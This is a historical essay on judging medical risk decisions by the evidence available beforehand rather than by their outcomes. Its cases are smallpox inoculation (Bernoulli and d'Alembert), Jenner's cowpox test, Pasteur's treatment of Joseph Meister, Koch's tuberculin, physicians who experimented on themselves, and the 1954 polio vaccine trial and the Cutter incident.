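D'Alembert complained that nobody had data on how the risks of smallpox varied with age, and he offered a method that needed no assumption about infection. He divided the number of smallpox deaths at each age by the number of people alive at that age, then removed that death rate from the life table. Dietz and Heesterbeek think this method is more widely applicable than Bernoulli's, since it also works for diseases such as cancer, while Bernoulli's is more useful for understanding how an infection moves through a population.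 D'Alembert's method required records of age and cause of death together, which most towns did not keep. His complaint was a good reason to collect them, but not to expect a different answer, because the assumed risk of inoculation was so far from the break-even point.

D'Alembert's main objection concerned the timing of the risk and the benefit. Suppose a person can expect to live *a* more years, and inoculation adds *c* years but carries a 1 in *n* risk of death. By the ordinary calculation, the person should accept if *c* is greater than *a*/*n*. D'Alembert replied that the person risks all of *a* within a month, while the added years come at the end of life, when he will be old and infirm. He saw no satisfactory rule for how much more the immediate risk should count, or how much less the distant years. *On the Duration of Life* (1768) illustrates the problem with a lottery in which half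 the players die at once and the rest live another 100 years. Players gain 50 more years on average, more than most people could expect, but nobody would enter.

The lottery does show that people care about more than average length of life. As an objection to inoculation, though, it rests partly on a misreading, as Gosztonyi (2021) points out in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, because the three years are an average over everyone. Most people would not have died of smallpox, so they gain no years from inoculation. The roughly 1 in 13 whom smallpox would have killed gain about 41 years each, most of them from childhood onwards.

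The danger of waiting was also less distant than d'Alembert supposed, at least for a child. On Bernoulli's figures, a child who had not had smallpox ran a 1 in 8 risk of catching it each year and a 1 in 8 risk of dying if he did, or a 1 in 64 risk of dying from it each year. After about four months, the accumulated risk exceeds the 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation. Even if the risk from inoculation were 1 in 48, this would take only sixteen months. The delay would change a father's decision only if he cared very little about anything beyond the next year or two.

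D'Alembert had a stronger case for a thirty-year-old who had so far escaped smallpox and might live where it was rare. Bernoulli conceded that such people could need "special calculations". *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024) notes that few contemporaries rejected Bernoulli's model because of d'Alembert, but that Condorcet and Laplace, two of the most important writers on probability, saw merit in d'Alembert's argument.

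D'Alembert also objected that a government and a citizen face different choices. Bernoulli wrote that the prince need consider only the whole population, for which a loss of 1 in 200 was a small matter. D'Alembert described a father deciding for his son. If the boy dies of inoculation, the father has had a hand in his death, and knowing that the odds favored inoculation does not comfort him. Gosztonyi, drawing on Colombo and Diamanti's *The smallpox vaccine* (2018), treats this conflict between individual and collective decisions as one of the thoughtful parts of d'Alembert's critique.

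The interests of citizen and state do conflict, but the citizen's interest does not always favour refusal. A father who lets his son catch smallpox has also made a choice, and on Bernoulli's figures a much worse one. He may grieve differently if inoculation kills the boy, but the boy dies either way. The interests of citizen and state diverge more sharply when a family's choice affects other people. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could not persist once about 80% of people were immune, so the last families to decide could refuse and rely on their neighbours' immunity. The first families were tempted to inoculate, because their own children would be protected while the neighbours risked catching smallpox from them.

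D'Alembert did not oppose inoculation. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) records that he accepted its benefits, called for more data on smallpox, and proposed compensation or a memorial medal for the families of people killed by inoculation. Compensation meets part of Fischhoff's test, under which a risk is acceptable only if everyone who bears it gains enough, but a child who died would have gained nothing from it.

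### Judging the two arguments without the result

Inoculation became widespread in England, and by the end of the nineteenth century smallpox was no longer endemic there. Bernoulli's paper, rather than this outcome, shows that he reasoned well. He stated his assumptions, used figures that others could check, and worked out how deadly inoculation would have to be for him to be wrong. D'Alembert's reasoning can be judged in the same way. He was right about the missing data and the limits of an average, though he overstated the drawbacks of acting early.

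If Paris had adopted inoculation in 1761 and patients had carried smallpox into every district, killing thousands, critics would have called Bernoulli reckless. But the evidence in his paper would have been the same, and the place to look for a fault would have been his treatment of contagion. According to Blower's commentary, Bernoulli assumed that artificial smallpox was 13 times less severe and 4 times less transmissible than the natural kind because it produced fewer pustules. He allowed for universal inoculation infecting 13 people for every 8 infected naturally, and concluded that natural smallpox still spread 32 times as much infection.

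That estimate was the weakest part of his case, because nobody had followed the contacts of inoculated patients to see how many fell ill. A careful member of the Academy could have pointed this out in 1760 and asked that inoculated patients stay isolated until they recovered. The criticism would have been just as sound if no neighbour had ever caught the disease.

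## Case histories of Jenner, Pasteur and self-experimenting physicians

Bernoulli argued from thousands of recorded deaths, but two of the most famous decisions in the history of vaccines each concerned a single boy. Edward Jenner gave James Phipps cowpox in 1796, and Louis Pasteur treated Joseph Meister for dog bites in 1885. Both boys lived, and people have since taken their survival as proof that Jenner and Pasteur chose well.

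### Jenner and James Phipps

Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, infected eight-year-old Phipps with cowpox on 14 May 1796. Six weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, a procedure called variolation, and Phipps did not fall ill. A modern ethics committee would object strongly to the second step, but careful parents of the time paid doctors to variolate their children, although the procedure killed perhaps 1 in 100. Deliberate exposure was also an old way of testing immunity. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that doctors used it on London prisoners in the 1720s.

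Jenner had reason to expect that Phipps would be immune. Many people in his district believed that catching cowpox protected them from smallpox. *The Life of Edward Jenner*, an early review of a biography, describes a young countrywoman telling him so when he was a young man. By 1796, as *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* recounts, he had documented a number of people who had caught cowpox naturally and later resisted smallpox or variolation. He also remembered the weeks of bleeding, purging and "starving on vegetable diet" before his own variolation, and hoped to spare others the same.

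If Jenner was right that cowpox protected against smallpox, inoculating Phipps with smallpox would do him no harm, and if he was wrong, the boy would go through an ordinary variolation at the ordinary risk. The only danger Jenner added was cowpox, from which people soon recovered. His choice therefore looks defensible given the risks known beforehand, provided that Phipps would otherwise have faced variolation or natural smallpox. To be certain, we would need to know what Jenner told the boy's parents and whether he kept Phipps away from neighbours, who could have caught smallpox if the cowpox had failed.

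The result was also better evidence than most single successes. If 1 in 20 unprotected children showed no reaction to variolation, Phipps's lack of reaction was 20 times as likely with protection from cowpox as without it. The plant director's vessel, by contrast, would probably have held whether the crack was shallow or deep, so its holding was weak evidence of the crack's depth.

Jenner's test of one child after six weeks could not show how often cowpox protected people or harmed them, or how long the protection lasted. The Royal Society declined to publish his paper. Jenner waited two years for cowpox to return, inoculated a few more people and published his *Inquiry* privately in 1798.

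Much of the *Inquiry*'s evidence came from the natural cases, which are easy to select unintentionally because people remember the milkmaid who nursed a smallpox patient and stayed well. If another milkmaid caught smallpox, Jenner could say that she had only had "spurious" cowpox, which gave no protection. He may have been right, but unless doctors could identify the spurious kind beforehand, no failure would count against his theory. He seems to have seen the problem, since *History of the Inoculation of the Cow-Pox* (1799), a journal's notice of his second book, lists the means of telling the two kinds apart as its first subject.

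According to the same notice, the main aim of the *Inquiry* was to prompt a wider investigation. The evidence was good enough for that, though not for vaccinating a whole country. Other doctors did much of the remaining work. In *The Evidence Relative to Dr. Jenner's Petition*, a founder of the Cow-Pox Institution testified that several of them had disproved Jenner's claim that cowpox came from a disease of horses' heels. He was a rival with his own claim to credit, but the correction shows how unsettled the subject still was in 1798.

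### Pasteur and Joseph Meister

Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but this usually takes weeks after a bite, and Pasteur hoped to make patients immune before then. On 6 July 1885 a mother from Alsace brought him her nine-year-old son, Joseph Meister, whom a dog had bitten 14 times. The physician Joseph Grancher injected the boy with spinal cord from rabbits that had died of rabies. He began with cord that had dried long enough to be nearly harmless and ended with fully virulent cord. Meister never developed rabies, although Pasteur acknowledged that the last injections could have given it to him.

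Pasteur asked his family never to make his laboratory notebooks public, according to Times Higher Education's *The legend of Pasteur turns sour* (1995). In *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995), the historian Gerald Geison compared the notebooks, which had since become available, with Pasteur's publications. According to *Louis Pasteur*, a 2022 review of Pasteur's career, Geison found that between August 1884 and May 1885 Pasteur had tried three treatments on 26 bitten dogs, with an overall success rate of 62%. (*Misconduct in science and medicine* (2025) puts it at about 75%.) None of the three was the treatment Meister received. The success rate also means little unless we know how many of the dogs would have survived without treatment.

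Max Perutz, a Nobel Prize-winning molecular biologist, defended Pasteur in a hostile 1995 review of Geison's book in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that Pasteur had begun a new trial on dogs 40 days before Meister arrived. In earlier experiments Pasteur had given the most virulent cord first, but in this trial he gave it last, as he later did with Meister. None of the dogs in the new trial caught rabies. Perutz counted 27 days between their last injection and Meister's first, which he thought was long enough for symptoms to appear.

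The new trial provided some evidence, but not much. Pasteur started injecting 20 dogs on 28 May and 3 June, and another 20 in the last week of June, too late to reveal much by 6 July. By the bound used earlier, 20 healthy dogs rule out only a risk above 14% that the injections cause rabies. Perutz describes the trial as a test of whether the injections were safe, not whether they would save an animal already bitten.

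Pasteur had also treated two people. On 2 May a 61-year-old man received two injections before the hospital authorities stopped the treatment. He recovered, but it is doubtful that he had rabies. An 11-year-old girl received her first injection on 22 June and died the next day, probably because the disease was too far advanced. Pasteur could learn little from either case about how the treatment would affect a child who was still healthy.

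Whether to treat Meister depended above all on how likely he was to die without treatment. Call that chance p, the share of such deaths that the vaccine would prevent e, and the chance that the injections would themselves cause rabies q. The treatment made Meister safer, roughly, if

p × e > q

*Misconduct in science and medicine* states that only 16% of people bitten by a rabid dog develop the disease. If that figure applied to Meister, a vaccine that prevented half of deaths would lower his risk by 8 percentage points. The dog trial could not rule out a 14% chance that the injections would kill him. But Meister had many bites, some very deep. If they gave him an 80% chance of rabies, the same vaccine would lower his risk by 40 points, and treating him was clearly right.

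The dog might not have been rabid, which would make p smaller. It had attacked the boy and then its owner, and after the owner shot it, people found hay, straw and wood in its stomach. Perutz thought these facts left "no doubt" that it was rabid. Michel Peter, a physician and Pasteur's most persistent critic, told the Academy of Medicine that doctors had abandoned stomach contents as proof of rabies. Nobody inoculated rabbits with tissue from the dog's brain, the test that could have settled the question.

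Pasteur's collaborator Émile Roux may have had similar doubts. According to the 2022 review, Roux refused to take part because the evidence from dogs was weak, but Perutz objects that Geison cited no document showing that Roux refused. Pasteur had no medical degree, so a doctor had to give the injections. He consulted two, and one of them, the neurologist Alfred Vulpian, examined the bites and judged the dog experiments conclusive enough to go ahead.

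In a 1996 letter to The New York Review of Books, Geison asked, "What if Pasteur's attempt had failed? Would Perutz still consider it ethical?" Perutz replied, "Yes, surely." He thought Pasteur would have been heartless not to try, because the dog was rabid and bites like Meister's were known to kill. He took the same view of Christiaan Barnard's first heart transplant in 1967, although the patient died within weeks, and he refused to justify either decision by the lives it later saved.

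That is a good answer to the charge of outcome bias, though Perutz did not always keep to it. He had called Meister's treatment a "successful attempt" to save his life, and Geison pointed out that nobody can know whether it saved him. In 1997 William Summers, a Yale biophysicist, accused Perutz of hindsight in another letter to The New York Review of Books, and Perutz again replied that the dog had clearly been rabid. Geison had called the decision "ethically dubious by the then prevailing standards", so his ethical dispute with Perutz is largely a disagreement about p.

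On the evidence Pasteur had, treating Meister looks defensible if the dog was probably rabid and the bites were as dangerous as Perutz believed, but reckless if Meister faced only the average risk. A test of the dog's brain and a trial of the same injections on bitten dogs would have done much to settle the matter, but the boy could not wait for the trial.

Defenders also cite the vaccine's later record. Of the 7,893 people Pasteur's institute treated between 1886 and 1889, 0.67% died, while more than 98% of people with rabies die. Comparing these rates is misleading because many of those treated had never been infected. Philippe Decourt, a modern critic of Pasteur, estimated that France had 28.5 cases of rabies a year before the vaccine. About 1,660 French people a year received the treatment. If they included everyone who would have caught the disease, about 1.7% of them would have died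 without treatment, and the vaccine prevented roughly 60% of those deaths. The true share could be higher, since doctors may have missed cases, or lower, since some victims never reached Paris.

### Koch's tuberculin

In August 1890 Robert Koch, the German physician who had discovered the tuberculosis bacterium, told a medical congress in Berlin that he had found a remedy for the disease. He said it protected guinea pigs and halted tuberculosis in those already ill. *Vaccine Development Against Tuberculosis Over the Last 140 Years* describes how patients came to Berlin from all over the world while Koch kept the composition of the remedy, later called tuberculin, secret. In 1882 he had rebuked Pasteur for the same kind of secrecy, insisting that anyone who asks scientists for their trust must publish methods that others can check.

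According to *Not so Bad*, an American journal's report of August 1891, Prussian clinics gave 2,172 people more than 17,500 injections in about six weeks. *Official Report of the Results of Koch’s Treatment* gives the results for 1,061 patients with tuberculosis of the internal organs. Doctors recorded 13 as cured and 365 as improved, while 586 were no better and 46 died. There was no untreated group, so nobody could tell how many of the 46 deaths and 365 improvements would have happened without the injections. *Official Report* found the figures discouraging, but *Not so Bad* presented them as good news and left out the patients who had not improved.

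Doctors soon abandoned tuberculin as a cure but kept it as a diagnostic test. The president of a Bristol medical society said in *The Teachings of Failure* (1892) that Koch had relied on "imperfect and insufficient observation". He added that doctors would have received the claim very differently had it come from almost anyone else. Because of Koch's earlier successes, they skipped questions they would have asked a stranger.

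Koch's guinea pigs and Pasteur's dogs provided evidence of roughly similar strength, but the decisions differed in urgency and scale. Meister had to begin treatment within days or not at all, whereas many tuberculosis patients lived for years, and Koch could have tested tuberculin on a few dozen volunteers before thousands of people received it. Even if tuberculin had worked, giving it to so many people so soon would have been hard to defend. Koch did not entirely control the timing. *Koch's Treatment—and Other Treatments* (1891) claims that officials forced him to publish in November 1890, and *Latent tuberculosis testing through the ages* notes that he had meant to finish his research first. To divide the blame between Koch and the officials, we would need his records of the guinea pigs and of any patients he had treated before that date.

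### Physicians who took the risk themselves

When Grancher accidentally pricked himself with virulent cord during a later treatment, he had to undergo the full course of injections. Pasteur asked to be inoculated too, but Grancher refused. Many other researchers have tested dangerous things on themselves, so the objection that the person at risk never agreed does not apply to them. *The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) lists experiments of this kind with infectious material from 1767 to 2022. Several belong to sets in which different people took much the same gamble.

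| Experimenter | Year | What he did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Carrión | 1885 | Inoculated himself with blood from a skin lesion of verruga peruana | Died of Oroya fever |
| Maxime Kuczynski-Godard | 1937 | Injected himself with the bacterium that causes both diseases | Caught Oroya fever and survived |
| Jesse Lazear | 1900 | Let a mosquito that had fed on yellow fever patients bite him | Died of yellow fever |
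| James Carroll | 1900 | The same | Fell severely ill and recovered |
| Aristides Agramonte | 1900 | The same | Stayed well |
| Werner Forssmann | 1929 | Pushed a catheter through a vein in his arm into his heart | Unharmed; lost his job; Nobel Prize in 1956 |
| Barry Marshall | 1984 | Swallowed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* | Gastritis, treated with antibiotics; Nobel Prize in 2005 |
| Arthur Morris | 1987 | The same | Stomach pain, and an infection that lasted three years |

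Lazear, Carroll and Agramonte worked together in Cuba on an American commission investigating yellow fever. Anyone who calls Lazear foolish and Agramonte brave is judging them by whether a mosquito infected them. Lazear knew that if mosquitoes carried the disease, as he suspected, the bite might kill him, and he accepted the risk to learn how to stop the epidemics. That seems defensible for a volunteer, though we would need to know how dangerous he thought the bite was to say how well he weighed the risk.

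Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, is harder to judge. His death helped prove that the skin disease verruga peruana and the deadly Oroya fever have the same cause. If he suspected the link beforehand, he knowingly risked his life, but if he believed the diseases were unrelated, he was accepting what he took to be a small risk.

Marshall had the strongest case for his choice. *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) argues that he understood the likely consequences better than the doctors who doubted that the bacterium caused ulcers. He expected an illness that antibiotics could treat, though Morris's three-year infection shows that a quick cure wasn't guaranteed. It would help to know whether Marshall had checked that the drugs killed his strain. Forssmann's choice was clearly riskier, and it is hard to call it prudent without an estimate of the chance that a tube in his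 heart would stop it.

In *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research* (2012), the physician Allen Weisse counted 465 self-experiments over two centuries, eight of which killed the experimenter. That is 1.7%, about the death rate of early variolation. But the deaths that Brabin and Brabin report add up to 11 among roughly 180 experiments, or 6%. They covered only infections, which may be more dangerous than other self-experiments, and their 11 include a suicide after infection with syphilis. Even so, they report more deaths than Weisse from fewer experiments. They warn that no registry of such deaths exists, so their own total may be too low. Any such list could easily miss a death like the one in *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, an 1888 notice about a Texas physician who shot himself in a mania that the writer attributed to cocaine he was testing on himself.

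A physician's consent to experiment on himself does not cover the people put at risk when others act on the results. In 1816 the French physician Nicolas Chervin drank the black vomit of a yellow fever patient and stayed well. His report led the French Academy to end quarantine laws in 1828, although drinking vomit could reveal nothing about a disease that mosquitoes carry. The Spanish doctor Jaime Ferrán survived his own cholera vaccine in 1885, then gave it to thousands of people, some of whom died because it still contained live bacteria. His own survival was almost no evidence about the risk to them. *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code* criticises the code of research ethics written after the Nazi medical trials for leaving room for potentially deadly experiments if the doctors also take part.

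### The cases that become famous

Discover's *These five doctors experimented on themselves and made big breakthroughs* reports that 89% of the 465 self-experiments supported the experimenter's hypothesis. Researchers are rarely right that often, so a likelier explanation is that people who learned nothing from experimenting on themselves seldom published the results, and historians seldom looked for such cases. Any doctor who gave a child a useless vaccine in the 1790s is likely to be missing from the histories for the same reason.

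Even the famous cases change as people retell them. A statue at the Institut Pasteur shows Jean-Baptiste Jupille, the shepherd boy whom Pasteur treated after Meister, fighting off a mad dog to protect his friends. But according to *Louis Pasteur*, Pasteur knew that Jupille had rushed at the dog with his whip and that there was little evidence the animal was rabid.

People can deliberately hide failures. In October 1886 an unknown dog bit a boy named Jules Rouyer. Pasteur was on holiday, so his nephew Adrien Loir gave the boy the injections. The boy died in November, and his father filed a complaint. Roux injected tissue from the boy's brain into two rabbits, and both died of rabies. According to the 2022 review, Roux and Paul Brouardel, who had performed the autopsy, then told the court that the rabbits had stayed healthy and that the boy had died of kidney failure. They believed they were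 protecting a treatment that would save many lives. A count of the treatment's failures based on the court record would miss this one.

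## The 1954 polio vaccine trial, the 1955 licence and the Cutter incident

Most people who catch polio never notice it, but the virus paralyses a small minority, most of them children. In 1935 two American researchers tested rival vaccines. John Kolmer of Philadelphia gave about 12,000 people a live virus grown in monkey spinal cords and treated with chemicals. Maurice Brodie of New York gave about 9,000 people a virus killed with formaldehyde. According to Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Polio Vaccine*, James Leake of the US Public Health Service reported 12 cases of polio, 6 of them fatal, after one vaccine or the other. Leake publicly begged Kolmer to stop. Nobody called Brodie's vaccine dangerous, but other scientists could not reproduce his results and judged it useless.

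If all 12 cases came from Kolmer's vaccine, the risk was about 1 in 1,000, and a preliminary test on 300 children would have had a 74% chance of producing no cases. Some of the 12 might have caught polio anyway. Field studies could have distinguished these cases from those the vaccine caused, but *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine* notes that researchers in the 1930s had no accepted standards for such studies. Anyone estimating the prior risk of a new polio vaccine in the 1950s therefore had to consider that an earlier one had probably killed people, and that a few hundred healthy volunteers were weak evidence of safety.

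### The 1954 field trial

Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh grew the three types of poliovirus in monkey kidney tissue and killed them with formaldehyde, hoping the dead virus would still produce immunity. His first human tests included children in institutions. *Polio Politics* (2024), an ethical history of the vaccine, quotes a critic who thought adults could volunteer for such tests but a "mentally defective child" could not. It then remarks that, "fortunately", the results bore out Salk's confidence.

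The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the vaccine, wanted to know whether it prevented polio. *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, by the statistician Paul Meier, explains why the trial needed so many children. Polio struck about 50 in 100,000 each year. If the vaccine halved the risk, a trial with 40,000 vaccinated and 40,000 unvaccinated children would find about 10 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

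The foundation planned to vaccinate second-graders whose parents agreed and compare them with all the first- and third-graders. Some health departments refused to take part on those terms. Doctors who knew that a child had received the vaccine might hesitate to diagnose polio, and families who volunteered might differ from those who did not. In about half the areas, the organisers therefore assigned volunteers at random to vaccine or placebo, and neither families nor doctors knew which a child had received. (Meier describes the placebo as salt solution, but Vaxopedia's *the 1954 poliomyelitis vaccine field trial* (2024) corrects this.)

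| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccinated | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas: not inoculated | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Observed areas: vaccinated second-graders | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Observed areas: first- and third-graders | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |
| Observed areas: second-graders not inoculated | 123,605 | 43 | 35 |

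The vaccine cut paralytic polio by about 71% in the placebo areas and apparently by 62% in the others. The difference is probably due largely to who volunteered. Volunteers tended to come from better-off families, whose children were less likely to have become immune through a harmless infection in infancy, so they were at higher risk than other children. Comparing vaccinated volunteers with children in general made the vaccine look less effective in the other areas than it was.

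The health departments disagreed with the foundation about how to measure effectiveness, but two members of the foundation's own committee had a more basic objection. According to ACSH's *Testing the Polio Vaccine*, John Enders, who shared the 1954 Nobel Prize for growing poliovirus in the laboratory, and Albert Sabin, who later developed a live vaccine, questioned whether it was safe to inject children with a virulent strain that formaldehyde was supposed to have killed. They also doubted that antibodies meant permanent immunity. The reply was that medicine rests on "calculated risk", and that many people would develop polio while researchers did more work.

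This argument was good but incomplete. Anyone could estimate the harm of waiting from the polio figures, but nobody had a comparable estimate of the chance that the vaccine itself would paralyse children. The *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, which reports the results, lists among its few assumptions that the vaccine would be "antigenic and noninfectious".

Evidence against the second half of that assumption already existed. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that in March 1954 two of the first six lots of commercial vaccine failed the government laboratory's safety tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The foundation's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks. Meanwhile, manufacturers made ten new batches and Salk completed a study of about 7,500 Pittsburgh children injected with commercial vaccine.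 All the results were negative, and the advisers recommended going ahead. They said the chance of live virus in vaccine that met the specifications had fallen to a point "below which it cannot be measured by practicable laboratory procedure".

The Pittsburgh study was too small to rule out a serious risk from the vaccine. By the rule of three, 7,500 children without a case exclude only a risk above 40 in 100,000. That is about 70% of the risk in the placebo group of the 1954 trial, where 57 in 100,000 children became paralysed.

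The organisers took other precautions. The manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each tested the vaccine before anyone used it. The foundation also used vaccine only from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, though Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore had made lots that passed.

### Salk's straight line

Salk's confidence rested mainly on how fast formaldehyde killed the virus. Technicians took samples during the treatment and measured how far they could dilute each one before it stopped infecting tissue cultures. When Salk plotted the logarithm of this dilution against time, the points fell on a straight line, as they would if each virus particle reacted with formaldehyde independently and at the same rate.

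Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, a 1956 paper by three government statisticians, work through a typical case. The mixture starts with a million infectious doses in half a cubic centimetre (cc), and the number falls by a factor of about 250 a day. After *t* days the number left in half a cc is

10^(6 − 2.4t)

At two and a half days this reaches one. After that, the usual half-cc samples mostly contain no infectious virus, so technicians could no longer follow the line, and Salk extended it instead. In *Formaldehyde treatment and safety testing of experimental poliomyelitis vaccines*, Salk, Krech and colleagues (1954) held that treating the virus for three times as long as the line took to reach one gave a margin that "guarantees absolute safety".

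Now suppose that one particle in 100 million sits inside a scrap of monkey tissue that formaldehyde does not penetrate. The number left in half a cc becomes

10^(6 − 2.4t) + 0.01

| Days in formaldehyde | Vaccine per infectious dose, straight line | Vaccine per infectious dose, with protected virus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 cc | 0.03 cc |
| 2.5 | 0.5 cc | 0.5 cc |
| 4 | 2,000 cc | 49 cc |
| 6 | 125 million cc | 50 cc |

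Measurements taken during the first two and a half days in formaldehyde could not distinguish these two vaccines. After six days, one is as safe as Salk claimed, while the other still contains one infectious dose per 50 cc, enough to infect one child in every 50, since each injection was 1 cc. Another month in formaldehyde would make no difference to the second vaccine.

Cornfield and colleagues also examined 104 batches of single-type vaccine from one manufacturer. Twelve had failed their first test for live virus after the process should have finished. Early on, their curves looked no different from those of the batches that passed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had presented research showing that Salk's procedure was ineffective, and that Salk did not make the proposed changes.

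### What a clean safety test can miss

If the line could not guarantee safety, the finished vaccine had to pass a test that would find live virus. Suppose a lot contains one live particle per litre, scattered at random. The chance that a sample of *v* cc contains none is

e^(−0.001v)

A 500 cc sample has a 61% chance of missing the virus. If the company then sells the lot as 100,000 injections of 1 cc, about 100 children receive a live particle. Testing 4,500 cc, roughly what the rules required after 1955, cuts the chance of a miss to about 1%.

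Live virus is harder to detect when the particles clump together. If a litre contains 100 live particles scattered evenly, a 500 cc sample is practically certain to contain some. If they are stuck together, with one clump per litre on average, the sample will contain none 61% of the time. Some scientists feared that formaldehyde hardened the protein around such clumps, so that the virus could not infect a tissue culture but could escape once enzymes in a child's body dissolved the coating. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no evidence for or against this.

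Cornfield and colleagues also show that a buyer may learn nothing about a lot from the fact that it passed a test. If every lot a company makes contains one particle per litre, the 61% that pass a 500 cc test are just as contaminated as the 39% that fail. But a statistician can use the share of lots that pass to work out how much virus the company's process leaves behind. If 80% of lots pass a 4,500 cc test, up to 5 injections in every 100,000 may contain live virus. Cornfield and colleagues therefore proposed releasing a lot only if it belonged to an unbroken run of about 20 clean ones. They credit Meier with a more general form of the result behind this rule, and he published his own paper on the safety tests in *Science* in 1957. In *Covid-19 vaccine safety and the public trust* (Meier, Morrison and Barker), his daughter and two colleagues credit him with advocating the stronger regulation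 that followed.

The field trial would have broken the rule. The organisers discarded two lots that had tested positive but used two lots made between them. Pathologists later re-read the slides and decided that all four had been negative. Cornfield and colleagues add that this explains why no harm followed but is not a "justification of the 1954 practice".

### One day in April

On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis, the epidemiologist who had evaluated the trial, presented his results in Ann Arbor before television cameras and 150 reporters. TIME reported the news in the University of Michigan's words: "The vaccine works." A group of consultants met there that day and agreed unanimously that the evidence warranted licences. The government issued them to six companies the same day. By the next day it had released 13 lots of vaccine, 4 of them made by Cutter Laboratories of California.

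The trial produced excellent evidence, but much of it was about a different product from the vaccine used in 1955. The trial did not include Cutter's vaccine. The 1955 vaccine also lacked merthiolate, a preservative that had weakened the earlier version, and the main safety data for the new formula came from 6,000 children. Finding no harm in that many children rules out only a risk above 50 in 100,000.

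Three laboratories checked the vaccine in 1954, but in 1955 the government also changed the testing and released most lots after reading the manufacturer's records. It finished its own tissue culture tests on about half the lots and monkey tests on six. The records covered only the lots that companies wanted to sell, not those they had thrown away. In June the Public Health Service admitted that live virus had turned up "not infrequently" after the process should have killed it, and that the Service had lacked the data to see this.

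Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at the government laboratory, had seen monkeys become paralysed after injections of Cutter's vaccine. By the usual account she warned the laboratory's chief, William Workman, but the consultants who recommended the licences never learned of her findings. The Public Health Service's published calendar of events mentions six production lots that passed full testing, but not the paralysed monkeys.

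The consultants may be excusable if nobody told them. The Public Health Service is harder to excuse, because it made the decision and its own laboratory had seen lots fail the year before. It could have asked each company how many lots it had discarded, as it did three weeks later.

### The Cutter cases

On 25 April the Public Health Service heard of a Chicago child who was paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. Six cases among 400,000 vaccinated children could have been coincidence, but the recall was a good decision on the evidence then available, because the timing was consistent with the vaccine being the cause and the paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb.

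A new surveillance unit soon strengthened the case against Cutter's vaccine. In school clinics that used it, 35 children developed polio in a month, compared with the 5 expected from past rates. Of 55 vaccinated children with complete records, 43 were first paralysed in the injected limb, about the same share as in monkeys deliberately infected by injection. Cases appeared in parts of Idaho where nobody else had polio. Neal Nathanson, who worked in the unit, recalls in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* that investigators traced the source to two Cutter lots.

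Cornfield and colleagues count 61 paralytic cases among the vaccinated children and 97 among their families and neighbours, who had never been injected and whom nobody had asked to accept the risk. Of the 105 vaccinated children who infected their relatives, 104 never developed polio symptoms. A doctor who followed only the vaccinated children would have missed most of the paralysis, as Jurin's tallies probably missed deaths among the contacts of inoculated patients.

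| Account | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cornfield and colleagues, 1956 | Paralytic cases | 158 |
| Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963 | All cases, paralytic or not | Over 250 |
| Offit, 2005 | Severe paralysis | 164, with 10 deaths |

The 1963 figure comes from the catalogue description of Nathanson and Langmuir's *The Cutter Incident* (1963), the standard epidemiological study. Paul Offit's 2005 book of the same name gives similar figures for paralysis, but its larger totals have a different basis. Later writers repeat those totals inconsistently. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* gives 40,000 cases of polio, while *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives 70,000 mild cases. Surveillance recorded far fewer, so these totals must be estimates of mild infections among the roughly 120,000 children who received live virus.

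Wyeth's vaccine also had a problem, with 11 polio cases in the school clinics against an expected 2. *Epidemiological indicators* attributes 37 cases to Wyeth and reports that the findings stayed confidential. Ordinary tests could detect the defect in Cutter's vaccine. After the recall, laboratories tested 16 Cutter lots, using less than six litres for the tissue cultures, and found live virus in all six lots that had caused excess polio. Small samples do miss virus, but these lots contained enough for further testing to find. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, Treanor (2006) blames a combination of failures, including an inactivation process that manufacturers did not fully understand.

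### Why the trial has the better reputation

The randomised comparison in the 1954 trial included about 400,000 children, and its result applied only to the vaccine lots they received. *Fool's-gold science*, a 2025 paper defending vaccines against their critics, wrongly describes the trial as a randomised, placebo-controlled test on nearly two million children and says that it established the vaccine as safe and effective. Histories, meanwhile, mainly describe the 1955 licence as the rushed decision that led to the Cutter incident.

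The 1954 trial and the 1955 licence both relied on Salk's process and faced the same doubts about it, so a fair comparison depends on how each set of decision-makers handled those doubts. The trial's organisers stopped when lots failed, had every lot tested in three places, used two experienced manufacturers and kept a control group that could reveal harm. The licensing officials dropped most of these safeguards while increasing the number of children more than tenfold. Running the trial was the better decision, and it would have been even if the trial had gone badly.

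If the vaccine in the 1954 trial had been as contaminated as Cutter's was on average, about 64 of the 423,000 vaccinated children would have been paralysed, along with many of their relatives. Newspapers would have asked why the foundation had overruled Enders and Sabin after four lots had failed, and the foundation would have defended its decision with the same extrapolated line.

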